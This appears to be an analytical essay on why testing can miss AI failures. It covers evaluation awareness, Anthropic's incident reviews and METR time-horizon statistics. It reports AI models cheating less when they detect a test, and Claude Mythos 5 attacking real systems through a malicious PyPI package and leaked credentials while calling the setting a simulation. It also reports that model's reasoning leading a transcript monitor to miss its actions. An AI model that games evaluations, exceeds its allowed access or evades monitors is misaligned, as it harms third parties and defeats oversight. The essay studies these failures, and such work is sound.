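Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, shows how testing can miss a harmful change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two versions of the model, only one of which was trained on exercises such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

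### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that a request looks like a test, whereas a diagnostic model cannot distinguish an archived scan from a new patient's. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and four co-authors had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance.

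Later in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule, less often when they were aware of being evaluated. After OpenAI's o3 was trained not to act covertly, such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases, but some of that fall may come from awareness of the test rather than better behaviour.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

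peralice calls the work very tentative. It tried one sentence in one environment, and the model may have read the sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring. But if tests contain such cues and real work does not, the tests could understate the cheating rate by a factor of five. Running more of them would measure the 7% more precisely and say nothing about the 34%.

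### Models that took the real world for a test

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In seven runs, the models attacked real systems.

Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

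The researchers restarted the model at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models said they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in one, and that it should not have inferred what they believed from what they said.

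Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as the original four. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an attack, so the rate would be higher among those that did. The search could also have missed something, as an earlier and smaller one did.

The failure rate looks very different when a model has the opportunity to fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The model ran without the safeguards included in Anthropic's general release models, and few users ask for a cyberattack, so 21% is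 not an estimate for ordinary use, but it is a closer guide for anyone planning a similar exercise.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning. None had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The 30% rate would be less worrying if the newer models could reliably recognise the real world, but a simulation cannot show whether they can.

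### What current evidence can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both widespread and unknown. It listed as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

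Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

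The doubt about detection matters most. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If the tests would catch the tendency 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, because the model usually recognises the tests and behaves well, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March about the sensitivity of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

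An argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its tendencies. But the argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and that is becoming harder to find. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to set one. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

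### Evidence other than tests

A formal proof can cover cases that no tester will ever try, and it can establish that a system always behaves a certain way, which no number of successful tests can do. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance and speed. But the proof does not cover whether the sensors report the right distance or whether the rule is wise. A proof also requires a precise specification, and nobody has one for a good answer to a patient's question. In the Anthropic incidents, a proof that the isolation software worked would not have helped if the proof had assumed that the settings were correct.

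Monitoring a system in use avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests because the cases are real, but it counts only the failures that the monitor detects. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the two systems made the same mistake, so multiplying their failure rates would have badly understated the risk of both failing.

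The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 did better, and would have stopped all three incidents that the company examined in depth. But with only three cases, the 95% upper limit on the share of such incidents that the classifiers would miss is 63%. (So few cases require the exact formula, because 3/*n* would give 100%.) Monitoring may also get harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

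Researchers can also look inside a model. If they could read how it represents its situation, they would not have to rely on its statements. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and found weak signs that its statements about the simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This method can reveal a problem, but finding nothing proves little, because no one fully understands what the activations in a large model represent. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

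## When one number is enough for a decision

Suppose a hospital could get past the limits of testing and learn its diagnostic model's success probability exactly. It would need to know nothing else about the model if four conditions held:

- Each output is simply good or bad.
- Every failure costs the same, and every success brings the same gain.
- Failures are independent from one use to the next.
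- Nothing distinguishes good outputs from bad ones in advance.

A machine that reads postcodes on letters comes close. Suppose a correct reading saves 2p and a wrong one costs 20p, because the letter has to come back from the wrong town. By the usual threshold, the post office should use the machine if its success probability is above 20/22, or about 91%. At 98%, the average net saving is 1.56p per letter. Smudges on different letters are unrelated, so a million letters will almost certainly produce between 19,500 and 20,500 errors, and the total net saving will be close to £15,600.

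Most uses of AI break at least one of these conditions.

### Failures with different costs

One diagnostic model might fail in 5% of uses, always by prompting a needless second scan, and another might fail in 1% of uses, always by missing a tumour. If a needless scan causes 1 unit of harm and a missed tumour causes 1,000, the first model causes an average of 0.05 units of harm per use and the second causes 10, which is 200 times as much despite its higher success rate. The second model is the better choice only if a missed tumour causes less than five times as much harm as a needless scan.

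The harm an error causes also depends on how people use the output. Pan and colleagues cite a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. The same fabrications in a student's first draft might lead only to a few minutes of checking.

Knowing the average cost of a failure would solve this problem, but the average is hard to estimate when a few expensive failures account for most of it. Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses on average, and 99% of its failures cost $1 while 1% cost $100,000. The average failure costs about $1,000. But a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of containing no expensive failure, and a tester who saw only the $1 failures would estimate the average at $1.

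### Many users, one model

A faulty update or a stored wrong answer can affect every user at once. If 1,000 people each rely on a model that is right 99% of the time, the expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there will usually be between four and 16. If they all have the same cause, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 people are.

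An individual user faces a 1% risk whether failures are independent or share a common cause, so the success probability is enough for her decision. It is not enough for a health service that can re-examine at most 25 patients a day. The chance of exceeding that limit is below one in 10,000 if failures are independent, but one in 100 if they share a common cause. However, people are likely to notice a common failure sooner than ten scattered ones.

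Shared failures also weaken checks, as happened with Mythos 5's monitor. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model often fail together. Engineers of industrial safety equipment allow for the problem with a "beta factor", the share of failures that affect every backup at once. If two models each miss 1% of errors and the beta factor is 10%, the chance that both miss an error is

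0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about 11 times the figure for independent failures.

### A hundred steps in a row

In a long task, one agent's errors can combine in a similar way. If a task has 100 steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. To have a 95% chance of finishing the task correctly, its error rate per step would have to be about a twentieth as high.

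This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the agent fixes nine in ten of its errors, its chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. How errors cluster matters even more. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails every 100-step task if it makes one unrepaired error in each, but completes 99% of them if all its errors fall in one task out of every 100.

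METR measures success on whole tasks instead of steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

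Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time, an agent's success probability on a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*),

where *h* is its 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

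The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors, or that the pattern might come from pooling people of different ability.

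### How long the horizons are now

Horizons have since grown so much that they are hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

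The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

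Horizons also depend heavily on the type of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on AI use inside companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from scores on a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. But METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks therefore may not apply to a company's own projects.

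### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, but appears to fall as a task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for every AI model and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much the value of *k* matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

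| Success required | Longest task if *k* = 1 | Longest task if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

On very long tasks the order reverses. The agent's chance of completing an 80-hour task is 25% if *k* is 1 and 35% if *k* is 0.6.

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that horizons at 99% success, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

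However, a falling curve does not show that agents fail less as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its failure rate within each task is constant, but its average success falls by 29% in the first hour and by only about 10% an hour between four and eight hours, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however good the data.

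Repeated runs of the same task help because they share its difficulty. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five leading models in the older of two data sets, it suggested that the rate rises. But this reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption with arithmetic chains, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Squaring the success rate for 24 steps would predict that 76% of runs get all 48 steps right, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop on the steps shared by its short and long tasks. Much of the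 effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Asking for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, brought the error rate back down.

The experiment tested two small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that write software. It still shows that a step's success probability can depend on the length of the task. Someone who plans a long job from tests on short ones needs evidence that this probability does not change with length, or a way to check intermediate results and restart from them.

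The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

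Success rates can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at a model's 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance of success on a randomly chosen task is 50% before any attempt and 83% after one success on that task. A company with recurring tasks can use earlier results to decide where to rely on the agent, so the condition that nothing distinguishes good outputs from bad ones in advance no longer holds.

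### Most inputs, and the few that matter

Some AI safety researchers distinguish average trustworthiness, which is good behaviour on most inputs, from high-stakes trustworthiness, which is good behaviour at the few moments when one action could do great harm. Suppose two models each handle a million requests, and ten of these give the model a chance to leak a company's passwords. One model leaks the passwords on all ten occasions and makes no other mistakes, so its success rate is 99.999%. The other never leaks a password but makes 10,000 harmless mistakes, so its success rate is 99%.

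The kind of trustworthiness that matters more depends on the job. If a model writes thousands of research summaries and people compare them with other evidence, it would have to mislead them often to change their conclusions, so its average behaviour is a reasonable guide. A model that monitors another model for dangerous actions might work perfectly for a year and still fail at its purpose by missing one.

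Frequent and one-off misbehavior also require different evidence. A model that is bad at keeping secrets, or at following a plan across separate conversations, is unlikely to be deceiving its users most of the time. But it could take a single clear opportunity to escape its developers' control without either skill. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems extremely rarely across Anthropic's records, but often in a test that gave it the opportunity.

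For the first model, p(*x*, *c*) is 0 on each of the ten dangerous requests, but these barely affect the average because they make up only one request in 100,000. To report them separately, a tester has to know in advance what dangerous requests look like and be able to create realistic ones.

### Counting severity in the score

A single number can still reflect how much harm different errors do if the standard for success takes that harm into account. The simplest way is to count only serious errors as failures. The model whose only errors are needless scans then scores 100%, and the one that misses tumours scores 99%, which is the right order if a missed tumour does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless scan. But this score ignores needless scans entirely, so a model that sent every healthy patient for one would also score 100%.

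A better way is to give each outcome *o* a value *u*(*o*) and take the average:

U = Σ P(*o*) · *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes.

If a correct answer is worth 1, a missed tumour 0 and a needless scan 0.999, the first model scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.99995 and the second scores 0.99. These scores are expected utilities, the standard measure in decision theory.

U can still be read as a probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person with consistent preferences would be indifferent between an uncertain prospect and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, with the chance of the best equal to U. But nobody can find this probability by counting good outputs, because it depends on the judgment that a needless scan is worth 0.999. A patient may disagree with the hospital about that value even if they accept the same error rates. The defender keeps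 a single number, but it reflects somebody's values as well as the system's performance.

The success probability of a single use is also not enough when failures can be shared, because it doesn't show how likely users are to be affected at the same time. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of people affected at once, because hospitals run out of staff to deal with them. For 1,000 users, each with a 1% chance of failure, the expected harm is about 110 if failures are independent and 10,000 if they all happen together. Expected utility can represent this difference only if the outcomes describe what happens to all 1,000 users.

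### A separate limit for each class of failure

The defender's other reply is to state a probability for each class of failure, as safety engineers do. European certification guidance for large aircraft sets these limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Average limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much less margin for safety, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
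| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

An aircraft maker cannot offset too many catastrophic failures with fewer minor ones. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This requirement addresses shared failures directly and cannot be expressed as a probability.

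The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction. Its limits for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems apply to dangerous failures, in which the equipment does not act when needed. An unnecessary shutdown does not count towards those limits, even if it is expensive. For equipment that acts only occasionally, the limits range from fewer than one dangerous failure in ten demands at the least strict level to fewer than one in 10,000 at the strictest.

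AI has no equivalent table. Pan and colleagues list standard severity classes among the things the field still needs. Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score is a step in this direction, but it averages mild and severe violations together.

Separate limits for each class of error suit certification, because each class needs only a pass or a fail. But they don't give a single number for comparing systems, which a buyer may want. Suppose a hospital allows at most five missed tumours and 1,000 needless scans per 10,000 patients. One model causes one missed tumour and 800 needless scans, and another causes two missed tumours and 300 needless scans. Both models pass, so to choose between them the hospital has to decide whether preventing one missed tumour is worth 500 more needless scans.
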